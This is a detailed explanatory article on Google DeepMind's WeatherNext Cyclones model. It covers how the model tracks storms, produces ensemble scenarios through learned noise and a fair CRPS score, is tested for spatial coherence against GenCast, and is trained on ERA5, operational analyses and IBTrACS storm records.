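The tracker starts from a storm's observed position. In live use, this comes from TCVitals, the real-time storm reports of the NHC and the US military's Joint Typhoon Warning Center. For tests on past seasons, Alet and colleagues took it from IBTrACS. This position only determines which storm the tracker follows, because the network starts from the weather analyses.

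The tracker then looks for a bump near the storm's last position on the next existence map. Between 18:00 on 7 October and 00:00 on 8 October, the real Milton moved about 94 km. If the network predicted this move perfectly, the new map's value at the old position would be 0.74, well up the side of the new bump. Even on the approach to Florida, when Milton covered about 170 km in six hours, the value at the old position would be 0.37. The bump is wide enough to follow easily from one step to the next.

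A candidate position must have an existence value of at least 0.3. A referee asked the authors to justify this threshold with a test or a tuning procedure. They replied that they had set it heuristically, reasoning that the bumps in the training data peak at 1, so a much lower peak is a poor candidate. They kept the value and added an explanation to the paper. The tracker also requires a minimum total of existence values within a fixed distance of the position, which should prevent it from mistaking a stray high value for a storm. The 0.3 threshold probably makes little difference for a storm like Milton at its peak, but it could matter for weak or dying storms, where a lower threshold would keep tracks going for longer.

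The model's evaluation uses a second, unrelated threshold of 30 per cent. Alet and colleagues calculate an average track only while at least 30 per cent of the ensemble members still contain the storm.

**Reading the values.** Once the tracker has a position, it reads the storm's properties from the other 15 maps. The centre usually falls between grid points, so the tracker takes a weighted average of the four corners of the cell, a method called bilinear interpolation. If a is the fraction of the way across the cell from west to east, and b the fraction from south to north, the value is

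v = (1 − a)(1 − b) v_SW + a(1 − b) v_SE + (1 − a) b v_NW + ab v_NE

For a centre at Milton's recorded position, a and b are both 0.8. The north-east corner gets a weight of 0.64, the north-west and south-east corners 0.16 each, and the south-west corner 0.04. Suppose the predicted maximum-wind map has 148 knots at the north-east corner, 146 at the north-west, 144 at the south-east and 140 at the south-west. The forecast intensity is then about 147 knots.

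A track ends when no bump near the storm's last position passes the tests. The storm then no longer exists as a tropical cyclone in that ensemble member, though it may last days longer in others.

The existence map covers the whole globe, so a bump can also appear where there was no storm at the start of the forecast, and the tracker can start a new track from it. The first draft of the paper stated that the model "handles tropical cyclogenesis", the formation of new cyclones. A referee objected that meteorologists do not agree on when a cyclone has formed and that the paper had not tested the claim. The revised paper omits the sentence and uses the term only to describe the tracker.

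The researchers did not add the test of formation forecasts that the referee had asked for. They argued that the wind and track probabilities they do evaluate already depend on predicting new storms, and that records of when and where storms form are especially noisy. They expect WN-C to be much better than ENS at forecasting formation, because WN-C learned from the archive which systems count as cyclones, while ENS is overly sensitive. That is plausible but untested, and a good score for wind probabilities does not show how often the model predicts a storm that never forms or misses one that does.

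The result is again a table, with one row per storm, ensemble member and time step. Google offers the forecast tracks for download in this form, including those of the individual members.

### The tracker upgrade of September 2025

Google began publishing live cyclone forecasts on 12 June 2025 with an earlier version of the tracker. On 25 September it replaced the tracker but kept the same network. Alet and colleagues then ran both versions on the whole 2025 season in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, and compared the results with the live forecasts, which were a mixture of the two versions.

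The first version of the tracker sometimes jumped from one place to another, so the developers added a pruning operation to the new version's search for the next position. The new version also interpolates a storm's properties at the exact centre, instead of averaging them over the area of the bump with weights based on the existence map.

Both versions produced similar tracks. Intensity forecasts improved noticeably, and wind radii forecasts improved by a very large amount. Alet and colleagues explain that the network predicts the radii for a precise centre position, and that the averaging had unintentionally smoothed them.

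This can happen because a wind radius is a distance from the assumed centre of the storm, so it changes if that centre moves while the winds stay where they are. Suppose hurricane-force winds extend 60 km from a storm's centre in every direction. If the assumed centre were 90 km south-west of there, the north-east radius would be 150 km. If it were 90 km north-east, the north-east radius would be zero, since a radius cannot be negative. The average of 150, 60 and 0 is 70 km, which is 10 km too large, even though each value is correct for its own centre. The storm's strongest wind doesn't depend on the assumed centre in this way, which is probably why averaging caused less error in the intensity.

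The wind radii in live forecasts published before the upgrade on 25 September 2025 were considerably worse than the network's maps allowed, which matters for anyone judging the model by those forecasts.

### The learned tracker against a conventional one

WN-C also predicts ordinary weather maps, and a conventional tracker can find cyclones in those without using the storm maps. Alet and colleagues used one such tracker, TempestExtremes, to test how much the storm maps contribute. TCTrack's *Tempest Extremes* describes it as popular software for detecting and tracking cyclones in climate data. Its first stage, DetectNodes, finds candidate storms at each time. In this test, the candidates were places with low sea-level pressure and a core of warm air higher up, the typical signature of a tropical cyclone. The second stage, StitchNodes, joins these candidates into tracks.

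The researchers applied both trackers to the same WN-C forecasts for 2023, with about 1,500 cases at one day ahead and about 390 at seven days. The learned tracker had lower intensity errors at all lead times. Its position errors were slightly but significantly lower at short lead times and otherwise close to the other tracker's.

The learned tracker has a small advantage in position because it can place a storm between grid points, while TempestExtremes places it on one. For a cell about 27 km wide, rounding to the nearest grid point adds a typical error of 11 km. If this error is independent of the forecast error, the two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Rounding then increases a 20 km forecast error to about 23 km, but a 100 km error, roughly WN-C's average at three days, only to 100.6 km.

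The storm maps do not influence the weather maps during a forecast, so a member could in principle show a low-pressure centre in one place on its weather maps and a bump in another on its storm maps. The close agreement on position in the test suggests that this is not a common problem.

A companion test compared TempestExtremes' intensity errors on weather maps from WN-C, which was trained jointly on weather and storms, and from a network trained without storm records. The errors were practically the same. The improvement in intensity therefore comes almost entirely from reading the learned storm maps rather than from better weather maps.

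### How a 28 km grid can give an accurate intensity

A coarse grid averages away the strongest winds, so forecasters before WN-C had good reason to think that accurate intensity forecasts needed a fine grid. WN-C's own wind maps also smooth out these peak winds.

One remedy is to estimate the wind from the central pressure, which is closely related to it. For the comparison with WN-C, the researchers improved GenCast's intensity forecasts in this way, using a relation that Atkinson and Holliday published in 1977 for the western North Pacific. In its original form it is

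V = 6.7 × (1010 − p)^0.644

with V the maximum wind in knots and p the central pressure in hPa. Alet and colleagues adjusted the numbers to obtain the best fit. This substantially reduced both GenCast's average error and its tendency to forecast winds that were too weak.

One referee questioned why the authors had modified a competing model. The authors replied that the comparison would have been trivially easy for WN-C without the correction, and they published GenCast's results with and without it. Another referee suggested a more recent relation from 2017. The authors said they lacked the capacity to redo the work and did not expect a newer relation to make GenCast or ENS better than HAFS at forecasting intensity.

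Milton shows that no formula based on pressure alone can always give the correct maximum wind. At 18:00 on 7 October, the storm's pressure was 908 hPa, for which the original version gives 132 knots, but its actual maximum wind was 150 knots. At 00:00 on 9 October, the pressure was again 908 hPa, but the maximum wind was 140 knots.

WN-C in effect learns its own conversion, using all the weather variables instead of pressure alone. If the winds on the map are always too weak by a similar amount, the network can learn to correct for that. This explains why WN-C lacks the bias, and its developers gave this explanation when a referee pointed out that WN-C has the same coarse input as the models they were criticising.

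This is only a partial answer, because a forecast can be right on average and still be far off for individual storms. To be accurate for each storm, the network needs enough information from the coarse maps to distinguish a storm that will reach 150 knots from one that will stop at 110. It is much less clear where that information comes from.

A storm's surroundings may largely determine how it develops. Wind shear, humidity and sea temperature vary over hundreds of kilometres, and a 28 km grid represents them well. The NHC has long used statistical models of intensity, which don't simulate the eyewall, alongside high-resolution ones. The storm's core may also leave a recognisable trace in the coarse maps, such as the depth of the low or the warmth of the air above it, from which the network can infer what the grid cannot show. The starting analyses may help too, since ECMWF produces them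 with a model on a grid of about 9 km before WN-C receives them at 28 km.

A check made in response to a referee found no significant correlation between a storm's intensity and WN-C's advantage over HAFS at one, three or five days ahead. If HAFS's fine grid were essential for simulating violent storm cores, one would expect that advantage to shrink in the strongest hurricanes. WN-C's own errors do grow with the strength of the storm (the correlation is between 0.38 and 0.50), as is usual for intensity forecasts. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of resolution, because it sets the average of many WN-C members against a single HAFS run, and averaging reduces errors whatever the grid.

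#### WN-C Mini

The puzzle is harder with the small version of the model, WN-C Mini. Its grid spacing is 1 degree, or 111 km, which gives 181 × 360 = 65,160 grid points, about a sixteenth as many as the full model has. An eyewall can fit inside one cell. The circle of 120 km radius around a storm like Milton contains about four grid points, compared with about 60 in the full model.

The network is smaller too. According to Hugging Face's *WeatherNext 2 Mini*, a page for a converted version of the model, it has 56.7 million parameters, against 184 million in the full model, and a mesh of 10,242 nodes instead of 40,962. The small model predicts the same 16 storm maps. Google released one trained network for each cut-off date, whereas the full model has four. Google calls the small model WeatherNext 2-mini in its announcement, while Alet and colleagues call it WeatherNext Cyclones Mini.

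Alet and colleagues intended the lighter version of the model as a demonstration for people with little computing power. It takes 20 to 25 seconds to produce a 15-day forecast on one of Google's older processors. It is less accurate than the full model, but its average errors for track, intensity and the extent of the wind are mostly lower than those of the earlier models it was compared with, including ENS and HAFS.

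In the first days of a forecast, the model's ensemble members differ from each other more than they should. Alet and colleagues attribute this to the greater uncertainty that comes with lower-resolution inputs. The excess spread also makes the model's probabilities of rapid intensification less reliable.

The Mini results suggest that much of the useful information is in the storm's wider surroundings. They are harder to explain if the full model succeeds because its 28 km grid is just fine enough to capture the core. But Mini differs from the full model in both size and grid, so the comparison cannot show how much of the lost accuracy is due to resolution.

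#### What "100x coarser" means

Google DeepMind states that WN-C needs data with a resolution of only 28 by 28 km, "100x coarser than traditional models". This must be a comparison of areas. A grid cell 28 km wide has 100 times the area of one 2.8 km wide, but the grid spacing is only ten times larger.

The number also depends on the model used for comparison.

| Model | Grid spacing | WN-C's spacing is larger by | WN-C's cell area is larger by |
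|---|---|---|---|
| HAFS-A, inner grid | 1.8 km | 16 times | 242 times |
| HAFS-B, inner grid | 2 km | 14 times | 196 times |
| ENS | 9 km | 3 times | 10 times |

"100x" is a fair, even somewhat low, round number for the regional hurricane models that forecasters use for intensity, but it does not apply to ECMWF's global ensemble. It also describes only the grid of the weather maps. The intensities and wind radii that WN-C learned from are forecasters' estimates of the real storm, based on aircraft and satellite data where available, and no grid limits their detail.

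Google DeepMind says that the accuracy at this resolution surprised scientists, and calls the full explanation an open research question. Researchers could investigate it by blurring either the storm's core or its surroundings in the input maps and seeing which worsens the intensity forecast more. The code and the trained networks are now public, so researchers outside Google can try this.

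## How the model produces many different scenarios

WN-C's ensemble produces different forecasts from the same pair of analyses for two reasons. At every step of every ensemble member, the software draws 32 new random numbers that slightly alter the network's calculations. The members also come from four copies of the network that Google trained separately, so their parameters differ.

Alet and colleagues call this design a functional generative network (FGN) because each draw of random numbers gives a slightly different function for predicting future weather from past weather. Unlike GenCast, it needs only one pass through the network per forecast step. Ferran Alet, one of the developers, says the model "works in one step by introducing random perturbations during the prediction process" (Meares, 2025, *How we’re using AI to help track and predict cyclones*).

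### Thirty-two random numbers per step

The random numbers enter through the network's normalisation layers. The 768 numbers at each mesh node could become very large or very small on their way through the network. A normalisation layer prevents this by rescaling the numbers at a node to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. It then multiplies each by a scale factor and adds an offset. In the usual form, the k-th number hₖ becomes

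γₖ × (hₖ − μ) / σ + βₖ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the node's 768 numbers. In an ordinary network, the scale factors γ and offsets β stay fixed after training. In WN-C they also depend on the 32 random numbers, and they are the same at every node on the globe.

Each random draw changes the network in the same way everywhere, but the effect depends on the local weather. Suppose one draw raises a scale factor from 1.0 to 1.1. At a node near Hurricane Milton where the rescaled value is 3, the result goes up by 0.3. At a node over calm ocean where the value is 0.1, it goes up by only 0.01.

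A single matrix converts the 32 random numbers into 32 others before they reach the layers, according to *Supplementary Information* by Alet, Andersson and colleagues. The developers added this step as an implementation detail and later found that it seemed to help training.

For member i at step t, made with copy j of the network, the perturbed parameters are

θᵢᵗ = θⱼ* + Δⱼ εᵢᵗ

Here εᵢᵗ is the list of 32 random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. θⱼ* contains the average values of the copy's parameters, and the matrix Δⱼ determines how far each random number moves each parameter. Most entries of Δⱼ are effectively zero because the noise acts only through the normalisation layers. For example, if there were only one random number, a scale factor with an average of 1.0 and a Δ of 0.05 would become 1.1 if that number were 2 and 0.95 if it were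 −1.

Training adjusts Δ along with θ*, so the developers don't have to decide how much the members should differ. The software draws ε first and then treats it as fixed, so it can calculate how a small change in Δ would affect the error, as it does for any other parameter. Where randomness makes the forecasts worse, training pushes Δ towards zero.

The model can also be described as a fixed network with 32 extra inputs. The *Peer Review File* acknowledges that the two descriptions are equivalent, but uses the term "perturbed parameters" because it fits better with the use of several copies of the model and resembles what weather centres do with their physics models. The noise is drawn from a normal distribution because that is the standard choice, and no other was tried. The forecasts themselves need not follow a normal distribution, since the noise passes through many nonlinear layers before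 the output.

The noise represents atmospheric detail missing from the two input snapshots. A 28 km grid doesn't show individual thunderstorms, so two atmospheres with identical maps can develop differently over the next six hours. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains given these inputs, however well the model has learned. ECMWF randomly varies its physics formulas for the same purpose, but those variations change gradually, while WN-C draws new random numbers every six hours and applies them to the whole globe at once.

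A 15-day scenario has 60 steps and uses 32 random numbers at each step, or 1,920 in total. These numbers, the two analyses and the choice of copy fully determine the scenario.

### Four copies of the network

A network trained on a limited record could have ended up with other parameters that fit the record about as well. This is epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about the model itself. Ideally, a forecast would average over every plausible network, weighted by how plausible each one is. Alet and colleagues approximate this with four, each of which started training from different random parameters:

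p(X | data) ≈ ¼ [p(X | M₁) + p(X | M₂) + p(X | M₃) + p(X | M₄)]

where X is a weather scenario and M₁ to M₄ are the trained copies. Each copy supplies an equal share of the members, or as near to it as the total allows. In the tests of the 2025 weather-only model, 14 members came from each copy, for a total of 56. In a live 50-member WN-C ensemble, two copies supply 13 members each and the other two supply 12.

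Using the same copy throughout a member makes sense because a model's flaws are present at every step. Suppose one copy moves storms 5 km too far west every six hours. After 20 steps, or five days, the storm is 100 km too far west. If the error were a random 5 km east or west at each step, the errors would partly cancel, and the typical error after five days would be √20 × 5, or about 22 km. (In the real atmosphere, both kinds of error also grow by themselves.) Switching copies at every step would turn persistent errors into random ones and make the ensemble too narrow.

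The model's four trained copies are a small sample of possible networks. Increasing the ensemble from 50 members to 1,000 gives 20 times as many draws of the noise but adds no new copies. The four copies also share a design and training data, so a mistake they have all learned does not show up as a difference between members.

### The starting state is the same for every member

Unlike ECMWF's ensemble, WN-C starts all its members from the same two analyses. It treats these analyses as exact, so the ensemble does not sample errors in them. The paper's first draft listed uncertainty in the starting state among the kinds the model dealt with, but the text was corrected after a referee questioned this.

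Starting from unperturbed analyses probably matters less here than it would in a physics model. Training compares each forecast with what happened next, and the score is the same whether an error came from a bad analysis or from unpredictable weather. The learned noise can therefore widen the ensemble enough to cover the usual effect of analysis errors. Consistent with this, Alet and colleagues found that for general weather, the spread of the 2025 model's members was close to the typical size of its errors at all lead times, even though that model also starts from unperturbed analyses.

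The noise cannot easily adjust for an analysis that is less accurate than usual on a particular day. For example, if no aircraft has reached a hurricane for 12 hours, ECMWF's repeated data assimilation can produce a wider range of starting states around the storm. WN-C receives the analysis without any measure of its uncertainty, so the weather pattern is the only possible clue that the storm's position or strength is in doubt.

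### How the score rewards the right amount of spread

Training needs an error measure that discourages both members that are too similar and members that are too far apart. WN-C uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole probability forecast with the one value that occurred. If F(z) is the forecast probability that a quantity will be at most z, and y is its true value, then

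CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

The term 1[z ≥ y] is 0 below the true value y and 1 at or above it, as F would be for a perfect, completely certain forecast. The score measures the gap between the two curves, and lower is better. For a forecast with no spread, it equals the absolute error.

An ensemble has a limited number of members instead of a full curve. For N members x₁ to x_N, Alet and colleagues use a version called the fair CRPS:

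fCRPS = (1/N) Σₙ |xₙ − y| − (1 / (2N(N − 1))) Σₙ Σₘ |xₙ − xₘ|

The left-hand part is the average distance between the members and the truth. From this, the formula subtracts half the average distance between two different members. In training there are only two members, and the score is

½ (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½ |x₁ − x₂|

Suppose a storm's true maximum wind is 115 knots. The table compares two pairs of members.

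| Members | Average distance from the truth | Half the distance between members | Fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 104 kt | 13 | 2 | 11 |
| 100 and 120 kt | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With two members, the score is zero if the true value lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the true value to the nearer member.

Members at 50 and 180 knots would also score zero by this rule, but the network cannot make one member come out low and the other high, because their random numbers are independent. A wide forecast often puts both members on the same side of the truth and far from it, so the rule does not favour absurdly wide forecasts.

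Suppose storms in a certain weather pattern reach 105 knots half the time and 125 knots the other half. One network always predicts 115 knots. Another predicts 105 or 125 with equal probability, which is correct, and a third network predicts 85 or 145.

| Network's predictions | Both members the same | Average score in that case | Average score overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 115 kt | Always | 10 | 10 |
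| 105 or 125 kt | Half the time | 10 | 5 |
| 85 or 145 kt | Half the time | 30 | 15 |

The networks with the correct and the excessive spread both score zero when the members differ. When the members are the same, the network with the excessive spread scores three times as high as the correct one. Over many forecasts, the correct probabilities have the lowest average score for any distribution of a single quantity. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

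The word "fair" refers to the second part of the formula, where the ordinary version for an ensemble divides by 2N² instead of 2N(N − 1). With 50 members the ordinary version subtracts only 2 per cent less, but with two members it subtracts half as much. Under the ordinary version, the pair at 100 and 120 knots would score 5 instead of 0, and training would tend to produce an ensemble that is too narrow.

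The researchers train the model with only two members, the minimum for the fair score. Two are enough to adjust the parameters in the right direction on average. More members would make each adjustment less erratic but would leave room for fewer weather situations in each round of training, and the researchers found the extra situations more useful.

### From separate scores to coherent maps

The software calculates this score separately for each variable at each place, then takes a weighted average. It therefore scores the marginal distributions, each of which describes one variable at one place. Users often need the joint distribution, which also describes how values vary together across variables and places. For example, an emergency manager with one rescue team and two towns needs to know whether the same storm could hit both.

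A hypothetical compact storm is equally likely to hit a northern or a southern town, bringing winds of 90 knots to the town it hits and 30 knots to the other. Three networks all give each town a 50 per cent chance of 90 knots. The first draws each town's wind independently. The second always has the storm hit exactly one town, which is correct. The third has it hit either both towns or neither.

| Network | Average score at each town | Average score for the stronger of the two winds |
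|---|---|---|
| Independent towns | 15 | 3.75 |
| Exactly one town | 15 | 0 |
| Both or neither | 15 | 15 |

The scores at the individual towns are identical, so training on them does not directly favour the correct network. Alet and colleagues give an extreme example in which separate models, one for each location, could have the best possible score everywhere and still produce unrelated forecasts for neighbouring places.

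WN-C uses the same 32 random numbers everywhere, and the parameters they alter are the same for every node, so it can't behave like the network with independent towns. All the random variation in the 87 million weather values of one step comes from those 32 numbers.

This alone does not rule out the "both or neither" network, which could also run on one shared random number. WN-C probably avoids such results because it has to give the right probabilities at far more than two places. Suppose one random number slightly strengthens the wind that steers the storm, so that the storm lands further north. That change raises the wind in the northern town, lowers it in the southern one, and moves the pressure minimum and the rain with the storm. If the number varies by the right amount, the probabilities are correct along the whole coast. To produce "both or neither", the network would have to create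 two storms or none, and still give the right probabilities for pressure, temperature and wind at every point in between.

Alet and colleagues similarly speculate that, with so few random numbers and so much sharing, the easiest way for the model to do well at all places at once is to learn how the places are related. They caution that this intuition does not guarantee good joint forecasts.

A member's storm maps and weather maps come from the same pass with the same random numbers, so a draw that moves the low-pressure centre north can move the bump on the existence map north too. This may help explain why the two sets of maps agree so well on a storm's position, although neither is an input to the other within a step.

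### Tests of spatial structure

One referee argued in the *Peer Review File* that training on separate scores could produce an ensemble with the right probabilities at each point but the wrong structure between points, and called this the central scientific question about the design. Some scales of motion might have too much or too little variation, or distant regions might vary together in unrealistic ways. Wind and pressure might also be out of physical balance.

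Three tests in the paper compare WN-C with GenCast. The comparison is demanding because GenCast's training, unlike WN-C's, targets whole maps, including the relations between places and variables.

The researchers pooled each member's forecast over areas between 120 and 3,828 km across, taking the average or the maximum of a variable, and calculated the CRPS of the result. The column for the stronger wind in the two-town example is a small version of this test. WN-C scored better on averages in every combination of variable, height, lead time and area size, and on maxima in 99 per cent of them.

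A model could do well on pooled areas simply because its forecasts at individual points are better. The 2025 model beat GenCast by an average of 6.5 per cent at single points, 8.7 per cent on area averages and 7.5 per cent on area maxima. Its advantage was no smaller on the pooled areas, which suggests that it did not gain accuracy at single points by giving up coherence. The three percentages cover different sets of cases, so the exact differences between them mean little.

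Wind speed is derived from the east-west and north-south parts of the wind, which the network predicts separately. Suppose the wind will be 30 knots and is equally likely to come from due west or due south. An ensemble that draws the two parts independently would give the correct probabilities for each, but a quarter of its members would have no wind and another quarter would have 42 knots. Alet and colleagues report that WN-C's CRPS for wind speed is about 10 per cent better than GenCast's at short lead times.

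The other derived quantity is the difference in geopotential between the 300 and 500 hPa surfaces, which measures the thickness of the layer between them. Warm air takes up more space, so a thicker layer is warmer, and a tropical cyclone has a warm core at these heights. WN-C's advantage on this quantity is about 15 per cent at short lead times. Both advantages shrink as lead time increases, and in the 2025 model they fell to 1 or 2 per cent at the longest lead times.

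A power spectrum shows how much of a map's variation occurs at each wavelength. A blurred map has too little variation at short wavelengths, and a speckled one has too much. WN-C's spectra generally match those of the analyses. The 2025 model's forecasts did not become blurred even after 15 days. Networks that produce a single forecast often blur their maps because they tend to smooth out whatever they cannot predict.

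The mesh produces artifacts in the spectra, as it did in some of the 2025 model's maps. Some variables, including the height of the 500 hPa surface, have a small spike in their spectra at the spacing of the mesh. GenCast has less of this, although it uses the same kind of mesh.

Alet and colleagues suspect that the pattern may appear because the model uses only 32 random numbers. So few may force the network to link neighbouring places that should vary separately, which lets the layout of the mesh show through. They suggest that a somewhat longer list might remove the pattern while keeping the maps coherent. They report no test of this, so there is little evidence on whether 32 is the best choice.

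Together, the tests answer most of the referee's objection for forecasts of up to 15 days. The researchers also cited the close agreement between the conventional and learned trackers on storm positions as a sign that the weather maps are coherent. But they did not directly measure the correlations between variables or the balance between wind and pressure, both of which the referee had asked about. A power spectrum does not show where on the map the variation occurs. Another referee noted that derived quantities are an indirect way to test how variables depend on each other, and the researchers replied that they had chosen these two for their practical importance. They called it surprising that training on separate scores worked, and left a full investigation to others.

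### How much depends on size and the number of copies

WN-C is larger than GenCast and has four copies instead of one, so the noise mechanism might explain little of its improvement. To test this, Alet and colleagues built a stripped-down version of the 2025 model with only one copy and the same width, number of layers and 12-hour steps as GenCast. They trained it only on single-step forecasts, leaving out the later training on forecasts of several steps.

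The table shows how this version and two fuller ones compared with GenCast. A target is one variable at one height and lead time.

| Version | Targets with CRPS as good as GenCast's or better | Average improvement | Largest improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, one copy, single-step training | 91% | 2.7% | 9% |
| Same, with multi-step training | 99.8% | 4% | 11.5% |
| Full model: larger network, four copies, 6-hour steps | 99.9% | 6.5% | 18% |

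Even the smallest version, which used one copy and single-step training, was generally better than GenCast on pooled areas and derived quantities. This is the best evidence that coherent maps come from the way noise enters the network, because nothing else in that version's design would produce them.

The tests provide less evidence about the value of the four copies. Between the last two rows, the researchers enlarged the network, added three copies and halved the time step, so the improvement from 4 to 6.5 per cent could come from any of these changes. Another comparison, on the probability that a cyclone passes through a given place, used the 12-hour step throughout. The small single-step version did as well as GenCast or better, and multi-step training improved on it. The larger network with four copies did best, but the network's size and the number of copies again changed together.

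A referee of the WN-C paper asked what happens with fewer than four copies, since the researchers had described the number as a trade-off. They did not provide that test, but replied that each additional copy requires another complete training run and that they had informally tried more than four and seen no significant gains. Four may well be enough, but nobody has published how much worse WN-C would be with one or two.

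### Perturbing the weather instead of the network

A network could also produce an ensemble by starting from many slightly different versions of the weather, as ECMWF's model does. It could learn which changes to make from past data, instead of using singular vectors as ECMWF does. Unlike WN-C, this approach would directly represent uncertainty in the starting state.

Each altered state must itself be plausible weather. Adding an independent random number to every value in WN-C's two input snapshots would produce speckled maps unlike anything in the training data. The WN-C team observed informally that independent noise in the input or output tends to leave fine-grained artefacts in the forecast. They note that other groups have needed extra measures against this. NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physics with machine learning, filters out some of the fine detail. AIFS-CRPS, ECMWF's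 machine-learning ensemble, puts noise into its normalisation layers as WN-C does, but uses different random numbers at each location. Its developers also had to add a filter.

One referee thought that adding noise to the input weather state often preserves structure better than adding it to the model's parameters. The researchers replied that they claim only that their method works, and that input noise might work too with enough engineering. They published no figures from their own trials, so it remains unclear which approach is better.

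FuXi-ENS, a model from Fudan University in Shanghai, uses learned perturbations that depend on the weather of the day. *Revealing the Potential of Learnable Perturbation Ensemble Forecast Model for Tropical Cyclone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 FuXi-ENS members with the 51 members of ECMWF's ensemble on all 90 tropical cyclones of 2018. FuXi-ENS had smaller track errors, and its members stayed much closer together. It predicted Typhoon Kong-rey's turn towards Korea well, while ECMWF's ensemble missed the trough of low pressure that caused the turn.

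FuXi-ENS's members were probably too close together, although Liu and colleagues treat the tighter grouping as a strength. In their results, the error of the average track five days ahead was larger than the spread of the members in most forecasts. The two should be about equal on average in a reliable ensemble. ECMWF's ensemble had the opposite problem, with more spread than error in most cases. FuXi-ENS also underestimated the storms' intensity.

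FuXi-ENS had an advantage in the comparison because it started from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which is not available in time for live forecasts. The comparison also does not show whether learned perturbations are better than WN-C's noise, because Liu and colleagues did not include WN-C, and FuXi-ENS and WN-C differ in much more than how they produce their members.

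## Training on past weather and past storms

Each copy of WN-C starts training with random parameters, so its first forecasts are meaningless. In each round of training, the software picks 64 moments from an archive of past weather and gives the network the two weather snapshots that came before each one. The network makes two forecasts per moment with different random numbers, and the software scores them against the archive with the CRPS-based measure. The software then calculates whether a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the average error, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. Each copy goes through 575,000 rounds.

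The network contains no equations for the motion of air or the release of heat in clouds, so it has to learn their effects from examples. The analyses it trains on combine observations with a short forecast from ECMWF's physics model. Where observations are sparse, as over large parts of the tropical oceans, the analysis depends heavily on that forecast. WN-C therefore learns from ECMWF's simulation of the atmosphere as well as from observations, and probably reproduces some of the simulation's errors.

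### Two weather archives

Most of the training uses ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF made it by applying a single version of its forecasting system, in operation for most of 2016, to decades of old observations. Upgrades to the system therefore do not show up in the archive as changes in the weather. Alet and colleagues use snapshots taken every six hours from 1 January 1979 to 15 January 2018, for a total of about 57,000 snapshots, or 5 trillion weather values.

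A live forecast can't start from ERA5, because ERA5's snapshot for midnight uses observations from 21:00 the evening before until 09:00 the next morning. The last stage of training therefore switches to ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 onwards, the same kind of data that WN-C receives in live use. These analyses use only observations made within three hours of the snapshot, and ECMWF produces them with whichever version of its model is current at the time. The training targets for rainfall, however, come from ERA5 throughout.

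The two archives overlap in 2016 and 2017. According to the *Peer Review File*, the team used both for those years, at different stages.

### Fewer than 5,000 storms

The third archive, IBTrACS, contains records of almost 5,000 storms. Even if each storm had lasted ten days and had a complete record, the archive would supply only 3.4 million numbers, less than a millionth of what ERA5 supplies. Because a storm covers so little of each map, the researchers give storm existence, wind speed and pressure a weight of 10 in the training score. They give the geopotential maps a weight of 0.5, half the value in Google DeepMind's earlier models, because the larger network had begun to overfit, fitting the past years too closely to do well on new ones.

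IBTrACS collects estimates from agencies around the world. US agencies report the highest one-minute average wind, while several others average over ten minutes, which gives a lower number for the same storm. A network trained on both kinds of estimate would learn to predict a false weakening when a storm crosses from one agency's area into another's. Alet and colleagues therefore take positions, winds, pressures and radii from the US columns of the archive, which the NHC and the Joint Typhoon Warning Center supply for the whole world.

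They also make some use of the other agencies' estimates, through an additional wind map. For the Chinese, Indian, Australian and Réunion agencies, they fitted a straight line that converts the agency's wind into the US equivalent, using storms from 1979 to 2015 for which both existed. The extra map contains the average of the converted values:

(1/|A|) Σₐ max(fₐ(wₐ), 0)

Here A is the set of agencies that reported on the storm at that moment, wₐ is the wind speed that agency a reported, and fₐ is that agency's conversion line. If two agencies report 80 and 85 knots, and their conversion lines change these to 92 and 96, the map shows 94 knots.

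The US estimates are most reliable in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, the NHC's area of responsibility. One referee asked whether WN-C might apply patterns learned in these well-observed basins to the Indian Ocean, where they could be wrong. The authors called this a valid concern, but replied that the weather data are equally good everywhere and that WN-C improved on earlier models in every basin in 2023 and 2024.

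That reply is only partly reassuring, because the tests use the same US columns as the training. If the US estimates for the Indian Ocean were consistently 5 knots too low, WN-C would learn the same error and the tests would not reveal it. Comparing its forecasts with other agencies' wind estimates or with direct measurements would be a better check.

Another referee pointed out that the NHC began checking the radius of strongest wind after each season only in 2021, so most of the training values for it are of doubtful quality. The authors ran a test for the referee in which WN-C had lower errors than HAFS and ENS on this radius, but they left the result out of the paper because the records are too few and too unreliable.

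### Six stages of training

Alet and colleagues train each copy of the network in six stages, the first two on a coarse version of the weather.

| Stage | Weather data | Grid spacing | Forecast step | Parameters that change | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ERA5 | 1° | 12 hours | All except storm outputs | 400,000 |
| 2 | ERA5 | 1° | 6 hours | All except storm outputs | 100,000 |
| 3 | ERA5 | 0.25° | 6 hours | All except storm outputs | 32,000 |
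| 4 | ERA5 | 0.25° | 6 hours | Storm outputs only | 5,000 |
| 5 | ERA5 | 0.25° | 6 hours | All | 20,000 |
| 6 | Operational analyses | 0.25° | 6 hours | All | 18,000 |

Stages 1 and 2 account for 87 per cent of the rounds. A 1-degree map has a sixteenth as many points as the full grid, so each round takes much less computation, and the network can learn the large-scale behaviour of the atmosphere before learning the detail. Stage 1 alone uses 25.6 million examples, so the network trains on each moment in the archive several hundred times, with new random numbers each time.

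Stage 3 switches to the finer grid but keeps the parameters from the coarse one, which is possible because the network applies the same calculations at every point, however many points there are. The designers divide each triangle of the mesh into four once more, which quadruples the number of nodes. The number of grid points rises sixteenfold, so each node receives about four times as many messages from the grid as before. In the 2025 weather-only model, which has the same first three stages, Alet and colleagues divide the sum of these messages by four so that the rest of the network still receives values of about the same size as in the earlier stages.

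Storms enter the training in stage 4, when only the part of the network that produces the storm maps learns. (A caption in the supplement gives stage 3, but this part does not change until stage 4.) The rest of the network stays fixed because this part starts from random values, and its early errors would disturb the weather forecasting that the network has already learned. In stage 5 all the parameters can change, so the storm records can also influence how the network represents the weather. Only 43,000 of the 575,000 training rounds, or 7 per cent, involve storms.

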